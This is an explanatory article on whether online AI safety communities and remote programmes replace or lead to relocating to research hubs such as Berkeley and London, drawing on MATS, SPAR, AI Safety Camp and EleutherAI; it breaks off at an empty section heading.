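# Do online AI safety communities replace moving to a research hub, or lead to it?

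## How people enter AI safety research, online and in person

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as testing what a model can do or working out what happens inside it, and some concerns policy and governance. In September 2025, the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people worked for organisations or teams devoted to AI safety, roughly 600 on technical work and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 400. Both counts leave out many people who do similar work in universities or companies under another name, so the real totals are probably higher.

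Many people first take part in AI safety from home, through a forum, a Discord server or a remote course. But many of the jobs are in hubs, which are cities or metropolitan areas with many AI safety employers, offices and researchers. The two main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Some people in the field think online work should lead to a move, while others think it can be enough in itself. Critics also object that the flow of people to hubs harms the places they leave. There is little direct data on who relocates.

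### The two hubs

The Bay Area's role goes back to February 2005, when the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved there, according to LessWrong's page on the region. The charity evaluator GiveWell, whose offshoot Open Philanthropy later became the field's largest funder, finished moving there from New York in February 2013. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours came in 2016 and left for the UK in 2019. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so two of the leading AI developers had their safety teams in the same city.

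Organisations were already tracking relocation by then. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area nonprofit that ran in-person reasoning workshops, reported in 2017 that having moved to the area because of its workshops was among the strongest predictors of a participant's "increase in expected impact". The center was applying its own measure to its own alumni, and the most enthusiastic alumni may have been the ones who moved.

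London's history as a hub is shorter and owes more to one company, DeepMind, and to the British government. DeepMind started there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 the government set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in London. The same year, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office for small research groups and training programmes.

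### Ways in from home

The oldest route into AI safety research is the public forum. LessWrong began in 2009 as a site for essays on rationality and became the main open venue for AI safety ideas. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main concerns. In *New start here*, the forum's moderators suggest that newcomers begin by introducing themselves in the welcome thread and then commenting on other people's posts, rather than by publishing their own.

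The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a narrower site, in 2018 to put in writing ideas that had passed through personal conversations with a few core researchers around MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind both sites, has said that in 2017 an outsider could hardly learn the field from public material, or only with more than 200 hours of effort. He estimates that by 2020 many people could get a workable grounding from 20 to 30 hours of reading. He made that case while asking for donations, but he also quoted Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

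Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but publishing there is restricted. Under the 2021 rules in the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong. Anyone else could post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit directly to the forum and get a decision within three days. People usually became members only after several existing members were excited by their work, and a professional job in alignment did not guarantee membership. An unknown writer in any country could therefore build a public record, but how much that record counted depended on the judgement of a small group of established researchers.

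Discord and Slack groups are quick and informal. Members swap results, ask for help and find collaborators, and now and then a group becomes a research organisation, as EleutherAI did after starting on a Discord server in 2020. Outsiders can see little of this, which makes these groups the hardest entry point to study.

Remote courses teach the basics on a schedule, usually through set reading and small video discussion groups. BlueDot Impact is the best-known provider. In November 2026 it was taking applications for courses on AGI strategy and frontier AI governance, and for an "Incubator Week" in San Francisco, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp for research engineers, meets in London but publishes its whole curriculum, so people who don't get a place can work through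 it alone.

Participants in remote mentored projects go beyond coursework and produce research under someone more experienced, usually part-time and in a team. SPAR and AI Safety Camp run projects of this kind, and Apart recruits through weekend hackathons. These programmes are easier to get into than full-time ones. Larkin cites a May 2026 roadmap that put acceptance at about 20% for part-time remote programmes and between 3% and 10% for selective full-time ones.

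### Fellowships and shared offices

A residential fellowship is a full-time research placement lasting several months, mainly in an office in a hub. LASR Labs runs 13-week projects for small teams at the LISA office in London. The Astra Fellowship lasts five months at Constellation, a shared office and research centre in Berkeley. By the end of either programme, fellows have done a substantial piece of work and spent months in a building with people who might hire or recommend them.

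Some programmes offer both residential and remote participation. OpenAI's 2026 *Safety Fellowship*, a pilot for outside researchers, let participants work in Berkeley or remotely. Another part-time programme that year met in person for one week and then ran remotely for eight to ten more. Fellowships have grown very fast. A spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships within the year, about twice the number who worked in the entire field in 2025.

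Shared offices such as Constellation and LISA are also an entry point, though a less official one. They put staff from several organisations, visiting researchers and current fellows in one place. Lightcone Infrastructure, whose forum was meant to end the field's reliance on personal conversation, also runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley that hosts conferences, researchers and residencies.

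### MATS

The largest residential fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its first full cohort, described in MATS's *Summer 2022*, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. By August 2026 MATS had supported more than 630 researchers, and that autumn it moved to three cohorts a year.

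Applying to MATS takes from August to November and does not require a trip to Berkeley or London. Applicants begin with a general form, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. In the winter 2027 round, empirical-track applicants who passed this stage then took standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Next they applied to "streams", each a research agenda under one or more mentors. The mentors read the applications, often held interviews or set tasks, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants ranked the streams, and MATS matched the two lists and made each successful applicant one offer.

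The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks (10 for the autumn 2026 cohort, 12 for winter 2027) at 40 hours a week. Fellows do a research project and present it at a closing symposium. For winter 2027 they receive $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. A mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and answers questions on Slack in between. Most fellows also see a research manager weekly.

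MATS prefers fellows to come to Berkeley or London but considers remote places case by case for exceptional candidates. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the decision depends mainly on the mentor, and many mentors are open to remote work, especially where family or other obligations make attendance hard. MATS says it prefers attendance because fellows have daily contact with their cohort and the wider community. Mentoring is hardly a factor, and an hour a week plus Slack messages would lose little over video. MATS's 2026 calls for applications don't give the number of remote places. Fellows who cannot get a US visa can often work from the London office instead, but MATS offers no visa support there, so this option helps only people who can already enter and stay in the UK.

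After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In January 2026, MATS told prospective applicants that it accepts around 80% of those who apply, and that about three quarters of all fellows went on to the extension. Location is more flexible at this stage. MATS strongly encourages fellows to work from Berkeley, London or Washington, but they can work remotely if their mentor endorses it. A MATS job advertisement, *Extension Program Manager* (2026), lists recent extension cohorts as 70 to 80 fellows, spread across the two offices and "remotely from cities around the world", but does not give the number in each place.

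MATS originally used the opposite order. Its 2022 cohort spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley, so the remote phase prepared fellows for the office. A fellow today may spend 12 weeks in Berkeley and then a year at home, about four fifths of the fellowship. Attending MATS is therefore weak evidence that someone has relocated. The newer MATS Residency is a salaried post of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. It also combines remote and in-person work, and Larkin says residents must spend at least a third of it in a MATS office.

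### Substitute, complement and feeder

The dispute over moving depends on three easily confused ways that online participation can relate to a research hub. An invented researcher, Ruta, helps to distinguish them. She teaches statistics in Kaunas, Lithuania, and spends her evenings on a Discord server about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

Suppose that through the server she finds collaborators, a senior researcher who reads her drafts and eventually a grant that pays for two days of research a week. She could get more of all this in Berkeley, but she has enough of it in Kaunas that she stays. Online participation is then a substitute for moving, and she would be more likely to leave if the server closed.

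Now suppose that her collaborators all work in one building in Berkeley and settle most questions over lunch, hours before she reads the summary. She has learned enough on the server to follow those conversations, and the people having them know who she is, so a month in that building would help her far more than it would have two years earlier. Here online participation complements being in the hub, because it makes being there more valuable to her and a move more likely.

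An online community or programme is a feeder if its promising participants go on to positions in a hub, whatever their reasons for moving. If one of the collaborators suggests that Ruta apply to a residential fellowship, she spends twelve weeks in Berkeley, and an organisation there hires her, the server has worked as a feeder. This is true even if she had planned to emigrate all along and the server was only where somebody noticed her. A list of Berkeley staff who were once on the server can therefore show that it is a feeder, but not that it made anyone more likely to move, because that depends on what the same people would have done without it.

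An online community can replace moving to a hub for some members and lead others to move, and the Alignment Forum was designed to allow both. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) lists a chance for "new potential researchers to prove themselves" among the things public discussion should provide, and a community that leads people to hubs needs to offer this. The forum's 2021 rules add a purpose closer to replacing a move, which is to let people with no professional or social ties to the main institutions contribute.

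Who an observer asks can affect whether an online community seems to replace moving or lead to it. In a hypothetical example, a thousand people join Ruta's server. Forty move to Berkeley or London for a job, sixty publish research from home, and nine hundred read for a while and do neither. The server leads to moving for the forty and replaces it for those of the sixty who would otherwise have had to move. Interviews in Berkeley offices about how people got started would reach some of the forty and none of the sixty. A survey of the server's members would reach mostly the nine hundred.

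## The case for treating online participation as a step toward moving

Some people in AI safety think an online community has succeeded when its most promising members move to a hub. One person quoted on LessWrong's page *The SF Bay Area* thinks "moving to the Bay is one of the best things a person can do" about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A forum member in Sheffield who disagrees with this advice reports, in *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* (2026), that effective altruists ("EAs") have recently faced more pressure to move to the Bay Area. Most of the people urging the Sheffield writer to move want them to work on AI safety.

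Different advocates supply different parts of the argument, which has five steps:

1. Employers, mentors and AI companies are already concentrated in a few places, above all the Bay Area.
2. Trust and tacit skill (the kind people have but can't easily write down) pass between people more easily in person.
3. Each person who arrives makes the place more useful to the next.
4. Nobody can move the whole field at once to somewhere better.
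5. Powerful AI may come soon, and building new centres would take too long.

Anyone who accepts all five will conclude that a promising contributor who can move should do so, and that time online is mainly preparation.

### What a newcomer finds in a hub

The concentration in the Bay Area is partly an accident. In a reply to *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans pointed out that GiveWell and MIRI moved there to be closer to their funders. But he added that the region probably leads the world in research on making AI more capable, which would be a good reason to put safety organisations there even if the field were starting from scratch. Some organisations still want to be closer to AI companies and other researchers. According to a 2026 planning page by Mox, a shared office in San Francisco, the AI evaluator METR was considering offices near the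 major AI companies. In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave hiring and contact with the wider research community as reasons to open a second office.

Economic theory supports the case for meeting in person. In *Buzz*, Storper and Venables (2004) argue that face-to-face contact is an efficient way to communicate, helps solve incentive problems, makes it easier to socialise and learn, and motivates people. They think it matters most where information is imperfect, changes quickly and is hard to codify. Much AI safety research fits that description. A newcomer can read a published method at home but will have more trouble finding out which experiments failed. Constellation gives a similar reason for its Berkeley office in a job advertisement, *Strategy Researcher*. It says a conference ends after a few days, while a permanent workspace gives people time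 to build trust. More than 100 people use the office each week.

The fullest personal account is *What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022), by a community organiser who had recently gone to Berkeley. The organiser had planned to become a technical alignment researcher without realising that MIRI, Anthropic and other groups started from very different premises, so that work on one agenda could be useless if another group's premises were right. They give this as an example of something that is hard to learn quickly from far away. The closer they came to a hub, the more grants, jobs and fellowships they heard about. Senior researchers they met in a shared office trusted them somewhat from the start, knowing that visitors had passed several filters to get in. The organiser guessed that someone who stayed at home and talked to people influenced by the Bay Area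 would get less than half of these benefits.

A year later the organiser added a warning to the post. Much of the trip's value had depended on their personality, their daily activities and the offices they could use, and getting much less was "quite a common experience". Perhaps as many visitors disliked the place as liked it. An unknown member of a Discord server who has no one to bring them into those offices may therefore be a poor candidate for the same trip.

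Some concrete examples support the idea that each person who moves to a hub helps the next. In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), a MIRI employee giving a personal view notes that they and Oliver Habryka had each worked at four organisations in the community, which required a critical mass of them in one area. Someone whose job goes badly can then find another without losing their friends. Habryka had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality were there, and he thought it very unlikely that he would have restarted LessWrong if he had not known a collaborator socially. The field's main online community therefore exists in its present form partly because people relocated.

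The field's small size strengthens this argument. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, has estimated that it has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If they were spread evenly over 20 cities, each city would have 100 to 200, roughly the number who use Constellation's building in a week.

But crowding limits the gains. A member of the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, replied to the organiser that meetings with prominent people and places in certain offices are at least partly zero-sum, because each person gets fewer of them as more people follow the advice. The head of a Berkeley coworking space, quoted in *What equilibrium shifts would you like to see in EA?*, called Berkeley real estate the main bottleneck to solving existential risks.

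### Why a hub is hard to move

A hub can last even if everyone in it would prefer that they all moved elsewhere. Suppose 400 researchers live in an expensive city, and each gains one point for every colleague who lives there too. A cheaper city would be worth 50 extra points to each of them, so they would all be better off if they moved together. But the first to move alone would lose 399 points and gain only 50. Moving benefits a researcher only once 175 others have gone, so all 400 stay. The expensive city is a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it.

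In 2022, a member of the EA Forum proposed centring the American effective altruism community on the East Coast because of its universities, shorter distances and closeness to policymakers, but accepted that people already working on AI safety in the Bay Area might be best placed there. A resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, replied that the Bay Area and Oxford had indeed become hubs for historical reasons, and that a cheap, central city such as Barcelona might have been a better starting point. By 2022, though, anyone founding an organisation elsewhere would give up living near the densest cluster of organisations and funders. Student organisers had spent that summer in Berkeley because they expected other student organisers to be there. The Cambridge resident thought a coordinated move would take weeks or months of the entire staff's time at the major organisations.

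The same person doubted that Boston, New York and Washington could together make one hub, because any two people in a hub should be able to meet every week. Even within the Bay Area, people who settle away from Berkeley often end up moving closer because a 45-minute train ride is enough to keep them from events, according to *PSA*, a post for newcomers.

In 2020 MIRI considered moving to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire, which would have tested whether one organisation could get others to move with it. A MIRI employee and their housemates went through everyone they knew in the rationalist community and found five people who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. MIRI stayed where it was, and Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, concluded that such moves are very hard, because MIRI had a better chance than most of making one work.

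People can solve the problem by moving together. The organisers of the Free State Project got 20,000 libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once that many had signed. A rich funder can also pay for a group to move. In 2022 many effective altruists were living temporarily in the Bahamas, then the base of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large donor to the movement. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* cited this as a sign that many people would relocate for a good enough reason. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the Bahamas did not become a hub. A promising newcomer can't bring about either kind of move, so they have to take the field's location as given when deciding where to live.

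Short timelines also make a coordinated move less attractive. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd gave 2033 as his central estimate for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, with a 20% chance by 2028. He thought planning should focus on the earlier cases, which leave less time for research and policy. Kidd was explaining how MATS chooses its projects, not arguing for relocation, but advocates of relocation can use the same reasoning, since a centre that takes five years to build won't help if powerful AI arrives in two. His central estimate would still leave seven years. London's history suggests that a hub can form slowly and then grow fast, since DeepMind had been there for 13 years before the government institute and LISA arrived in 2023.

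### How online contact can create a need to meet

Better online tools could strengthen the case for moving to a hub. Gaspar and Glaeser (1996) studied the same question for telephones and e-mail in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*. In their model, people make contacts and choose whether to deal with each one electronically or face to face. Cities are useful because they cut the fixed cost of travelling to a meeting. When electronic communication improves, people move some in-person relationships online, which reduces the number of meetings. But they also start more relationships, and some of these lead to meetings. If the second effect is larger, online contact makes living close together more valuable.

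As a simplified example, suppose Ruta, the invented statistician in Kaunas, had 10 research contacts before joining the Discord server and met 8 of them in person. Now she has 40 contacts and wants to meet 10 of them. The share she wants to meet is only 25%, down from the 80% she met before, but she has more people to meet. If the server had brought her to only 28 contacts, she would want to meet 7, and online contact would have replaced more meetings than it created. The number of meetings rises only when the number of contacts grows by a larger factor than the share needing a meeting shrinks.

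Gaspar and Glaeser concluded from their data that telecommunications "may be a complement, or at least not a strong substitute" for cities. The Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology*, another early test, found that e-mail use was most common in the largest cities, even among people with the same education. This would be surprising if e-mail replaced cities, though big-city employers may simply have adopted it first, and the economist who ran the test called the overall results somewhat contradictory. The effect may also depend on the type of work. Glaeser and Ponzetto's *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* describes how information technology let companies run factories in cheaper places while their leaders often stayed in the older cities. Glaeser's *City Air Still Makes You Free* gives a political example from the 2011 Egyptian uprising,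 where online groups mattered because they brought crowds into the streets.

This argument applies to AI safety only if online communities produce many working relationships, not just forum readers. Some of those relationships must also need meetings in person, because the ideas are hard to explain or because people are deciding whom to trust. Gaspar and Glaeser found that interactive communication works better than other ways of learning when ideas are complicated. But video calls are interactive too, so their result is stronger evidence for conversation over reading than for meeting in person over calling. Most collaborators both call and meet, and Panayides and Kern (2005), in a reply to Gaspar and Glaeser, modelled relationships of this kind.

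The contacts must also live near one another. If Ruta's 10 people live in 10 cities, moving to Berkeley brings her near one of them. She must also need to see them often. A commenter staying very cheaply in San Francisco estimated that it cost about $1,100 a month more than a non-hub city in Europe, or $13,200 a year. If a research trip from Kaunas cost $2,000, Ruta would save money by moving only if she otherwise needed seven or more trips a year. If she needed fewer, online contact could still lead to more in-person meetings without giving her a financial reason to move.

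### What movers and MATS report

Jones wishes he had moved to both London and San Francisco sooner. He thinks access to capital and to the places where people in the field gather far outweighs the higher cost of living, though he says his work as a trader and machine learning researcher skews his view. He also described an early Anthropic rule that staff spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. The company accepted losing some talent because it thought the benefit to its culture was worth it. But most of the difficulty with remote staff came from time zones, so a colleague in Vancouver might have been easier to work with than one in London.

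In a reply to *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, another mover, who went from New York to Berkeley, called it an incredibly good decision for their social life, but had heard that some people who arrived without a professional connection took years to find good company. The post warns readers against moving to Berkeley just because they enjoyed a conference there. A commenter who spent six months in Oxford and four years in London before going home to Melbourne suspects their impact has dropped a lot, even with one or two conferences a year. This is better evidence than a happy mover's account because the same person compares both situations, although Melbourne is also many time zones from most employers in the field.

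MATS prefers in-person attendance because of similar beliefs. According to MATS, most fellows have chosen Berkeley, and those who choose London usually want to join their mentor or prefer to be in the UK. One former fellow quoted on MATS's website calls the in-person programme "the most impactful and high-energy two months I've ever been a part of". MATS selects the testimonials it publishes, so they can't show how typical that experience is.

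While he was co-executive director of MATS, Kidd also argued that it mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway. He was replying to the consultancy Arb's evaluation of AI Safety Camp, a remote programme. Training a researcher, he said, takes a long apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, including "illegible knowledge transfer". He thought that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding and move to a hub, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails".

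If Kidd is right, most MATS fellows would have moved anyway, and the programme gives them a mentor and a desk when they arrive. He also reported that most applicants at the time came through personal recommendations or had taken AI Safety Fundamentals, an online introductory course, which fits the idea that online study is a first stage. But he gave no data on what rejected applicants did next, and he was defending his own programme. An organiser of AI Safety Camp accepted his account for MATS but rejected it for the camp, where people can try research without leaving their jobs. The organiser was less sure how MATS compared with funding researchers in cheaper places.

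### Groupthink and cost

Critics worry that people who live, work and socialise together come to think alike. The Sheffield writer suspects, on anecdotal evidence, that groupthink is more common in the biggest hubs. The organiser who praised Berkeley called it an echo chamber from the start, but a better one than most. In reply to the organiser, one defender of hubs argued that very able people do their best work when equally able people judge it, so they should gather even if a few of their groups go badly wrong, because a few others will do exceptionally well. That bet is reasonable if each group's mistakes affect only that group, but less so if the groups share friends and funders, as they do in Berkeley, because one mistaken idea can then affect which projects get money across the field.

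Another reply warned that climbing the social ladder takes time away from building things or learning the mathematics that alignment needs. The organiser conceded that networking mattered less for technical researchers than for community builders like themselves.

The other common objection is the cost of housing. The Sheffield writer bought a one-bedroom flat for £70,000 and estimates that housing in London costs three to six times as much. They argue that lower costs let people found an organisation that might fail, or take longer to find a job. One commenter replied that a person can save at most all of their expenses, while moving might multiply their earnings or impact tenfold, so people should go to the boomtown of their field, which for AI safety means Berkeley or London. The tenfold gain is a supposition, and the argument compares the largest possible saving with the largest possible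 gain without considering how likely either is. MATS pays for its fellows' housing and travel for 12 weeks, but not for the years after.

The Sheffield writer thinks an expensive hub may still be worth it for people early in their careers, people whose team is already in one place, and some people in AI safety who benefit from hearing news quickly. These are mostly the people whom advocates want to move. But the writer believes the benefits are easiest to overestimate after the first one to three months, which would make the case for a long visit stronger than the case for settling there.

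## The case that researchers can contribute without moving

People who argue for staying put can accept that hubs are useful and still claim that someone like Ruta can get enough of what Berkeley offers while living in Kaunas. Her mentor can be in any city with a good connection. A remote place costs far less than one in a Berkeley office, and she can keep her teaching job and her family's routine while she does research in the evenings. Much of what she and her collaborators produce is code and text, which they can easily share online.

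### Mentors and projects at a distance

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) matches aspiring researchers with experienced ones for three months of part-time remote work. Mentees put in 5 to 20 hours a week, and SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10. The autumn 2025 round had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries, according to Kairos, the San Francisco nonprofit that runs the programme. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIRI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. A mentee could work under someone from any of these places without travelling. SPAR doesn't require research experience, but some projects are hard to get into. The most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

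SPAR's organisers present it as training that can lead to a job. SPAR tells prospective mentees that most projects end in a paper or preprint with mentees among its authors, and that NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, have accepted SPAR research. SPAR makes these claims to recruit mentees and doesn't give a count of papers. Each round ends with a virtual Demo Day, where mentees present their work to people from organisations such as METR, Constellation and the Berkeley research group Redwood. One mentee got an AI safety job at Google during the programme and started it as the programme ended. So SPAR lets people do research from home and also introduces them to employers in the hubs.

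AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which teams work on a project for about three months. Applicants to its *11th edition*, which ran from January to April 2026, could choose among 27 public projects. Members were expected to work 10 hours a week and attend a weekly meeting. The ninth edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five per team. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* understood the camp as trying to work without established mentors because there are too few of them. That makes it easier to expand than a programme that needs a well-known supervisor for each team, but its participants may finish without a reference from anyone employers know.

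AI Safety Camp's organisers call it "part incubator and part talent funnel". When they were raising money for the 11th edition, they counted $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp, with about $594,000 of that going to a single project on policy proposals for high-risk AI. The camp reported that its 2025 edition led to published papers and follow-up grants, and that some participants moved into full-time AI safety work. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed that without the camp it would have taken at least another year to find full-time work in the field.

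The organisers also list nearly 60 positions they know alumni have taken, including internships and founders' roles. Nine were at Apollo Research and Conjecture, two London organisations. Others were at groups with less need of a hub, including EleutherAI, which works online. The list is incomplete, can include the same person more than once, and gives employers rather than home addresses. It shows that a part-time remote project can come before a career in AI safety, but not how many alumni moved.

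Apart Research's hackathons take even less time. Someone with a full-time job can try research for a weekend and stop there if it doesn't suit them.

### What a remote place costs

In its appeal for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp estimated that $300,000 would pay for 40 projects and stipends to support more than 150 people, or about $2,000 a person. The MATS stipend is $19,200, nearly ten times as much, not counting housing and travel.

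Much of this gap comes from the difference in hours. A MATS fellow works about 480 hours in the programme, and a camp participant about 130. The camp would have cost around $15 per hour of a participant's work, while the MATS stipend alone comes to $40 an hour. Remote work is still cheaper per hour, but partly because the participants accept less money. A camp team member on the planned stipend of $1,000 would earn under $8 an hour. The organisers offered stipends only to people who said the money would help their work, and they could run a smaller camp without stipends. Another employer, a university or a participant's own savings covers most of the living costs.

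People who already have an income can try the field through an unpaid remote project without asking a funder for support. But a paid fellowship in Berkeley may be easier to afford than an unpaid project at home for someone with no other income. Remote programmes more reliably widen access for people who live far from a hub than for people with little money.

The saving is clearer when a funder pays a researcher's living costs for years. San Francisco is estimated to cost $13,200 a year more than a cheap European city, which is enough to pay for six camp places. The price difference doesn't show whether a researcher would produce enough extra work in San Francisco to justify that money.

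### EleutherAI, a laboratory on a Discord server

EleutherAI is the best-documented example of people in this field doing large research projects without an office. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described but not released. Leahy had free use of Google's AI chips through a research scheme. The founders didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do (EleutherAI, 2021). Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields.

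Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how the group's server turned volunteers into research teams. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone and then recruited collaborators on the server. Once they had a clear plan, they could ask to use computing power that donors had lent to EleutherAI, and sometimes for a channel of their own. Nearly every channel was public, so people outside the project could follow its progress and offer help when something broke.

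The members worked almost entirely in text, apart from a few regular voice sessions such as reading groups, so people on opposite sides of the world could contribute to the same discussion at different hours. Time zones, which Andy Jones named as Anthropic's main difficulty with remote staff, matter less to a group that works this way.

Writing everything down also helped pass on the tacit knowledge that advocates of hubs expect people to pick up in person. Because the server was informal, members felt comfortable posting half-supported guesses, details of their code and failed experiments, all of which newcomers could search. Phang and colleagues had seen people with little computer science background and no research experience become core contributors, or even lead projects, within weeks. This evidence comes from their own group, and they call it anecdotal. It at least shows that a person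 can learn some tacit skills by reading other people's working conversations, without being in the same place.

In their first two years, the volunteers compiled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, and posted a paper describing it on New Year's Day 2021. They then released the GPT-Neo models that March, GPT-J in June, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, which was for a time the largest open-source language model. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B free of charge in exchange for public thanks and the free release of the model. Gao and others also wrote an evaluation toolkit that later became the standard way to test open models.

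Much of this was general AI research. EleutherAI's members thought the research would help safety, because independent researchers can't study the dangers of models they aren't allowed to examine. The server also had channels on alignment and a reading group for beginners, and some of its discussions indirectly reached the Alignment Forum.

Openness created a problem for safety work, however, because a public server can't easily contain a dangerous idea once someone has posted it. When Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, a company for alignment research, they chose to keep results private unless a review approved their release. Leahy said this was partly because such ideas had been difficult to handle at EleutherAI. A fully remote company can avoid this problem by keeping its channels private, but most newcomers can only get into open groups.

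Keeping the volunteers was harder than attracting them. Members lost interest and delivered work late or not at all. EleutherAI later admitted that it is very hard to keep people when you teach them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then ask them to work for free. Leahy had already concluded that unpaid people won't do boring tasks. In 2022 several leaders left for other employers, and the remaining active members were mostly working on projects organised elsewhere. Others followed them to those projects, which left even less research on the server. For several months, members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

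Stella Biderman, who had offers from AI companies, spent that summer planning to turn EleutherAI into a nonprofit. She persuaded researchers to bring projects back to the server and helped contributors find funding to work on them part-time. In early 2023 EleutherAI announced a research institute, funded by donations and grants, and said that more than twenty of its regular contributors were now doing research full-time. It explained that doing AI research on top of a forty-hour job was unsustainable for most people. This limits the argument that research fits easily around a job, since part-time work may suit a three-month project but not several years of serious research.

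By December 2026, EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and still ran mainly through the public server. It reports that its research has produced more than 200 papers. According to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*, more than 150 community researchers from over 30 countries take part. EleutherAI also runs a five-week online internship for people with little research experience, and gives money and computing power to research groups elsewhere so they can set their own agendas.

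EleutherAI's server is less open to beginners than it was in 2022. Phang and colleagues described newcomers learning by joining existing projects, but EleutherAI now asks people who come to learn about AI research mainly to observe. The internship may replace some of that access, but it runs for a fixed period and has an intake, so someone who finds the server at another time can't join it right away.

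EleutherAI's early success may also be hard to repeat because it came during the pandemic. Jason Phang, then a doctoral student in New York, wrote in 2021 that the server had replaced water-cooler conversations when many people were suddenly cut off from each other. Many researchers had no office to go to, so an online group had less competition for their time. EleutherAI has survived since then, which suggests that an online group can work in ordinary conditions, though with paid staff at the centre.

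### Where EleutherAI's people went

All three EleutherAI founders left to work on alignment full-time, according to the group's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*. Leahy and Black co-founded Conjecture, which opened in March 2022. Conjecture announced that it was based in London and that its founders and early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni. Black later joined Britain's AI Security Institute, also in London, where he builds tests of how independently AI agents can act, according to MATS's *Sid Black*. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, then became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

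Gao went to OpenAI in San Francisco to continue his alignment research. Ben Wang, who led the work on GPT-J, also joined OpenAI. Stability AI hired most of the people on the server with image-generation experience. Some of them kept working with EleutherAI's members, but the research gradually moved off the server. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, a lab that grew out of EleutherAI and had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers within eight months.

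Stella Biderman ran EleutherAI in 2023 while working as a lead scientist at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, according to Gradient Dissent's *Stella Biderman*, and she was still its executive director at the end of 2026. Nora Belrose took over a stalled interpretability project and now heads the interpretability team. Shivanshu Purohit began as a volunteer and credited friends on the server with much of the help that got him his first stable job. He was one of three people chosen to run the new institute in 2023, and of the three, EleutherAI's *Staff* now lists only Biderman.

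This is strong evidence that online communities lead people to move to hubs. The founders became known through a Discord server and, within about two years of starting it, had left for organisations in London and San Francisco. When he left, Leahy wrote that EleutherAI had given him the "skills and friendships" he needed for his next steps.

But the reasons these people gave for leaving were mostly about pay and organisation. Leahy and Biderman both decided a loose group of volunteers could not do the work they wanted. Leahy founded a company and Biderman a remote nonprofit, and both could then pay people to do the tedious parts. Distance may have contributed in ways nobody mentioned, but the case doesn't show that working online drove people away. A remote employer with enough money might have kept some of them.

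It also doesn't show that money would have kept them all. Two of the institute's first three leaders are no longer on its staff, but EleutherAI's announcements don't include their reasons, and they may have taken other remote jobs. Public statements also more reliably include a new employer than a new address. Black, who co-founded one London organisation and joined another, probably worked in London. For people who joined Stability AI or CarperAI, the employer is much weaker evidence of where they lived.

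### Who hires remotely

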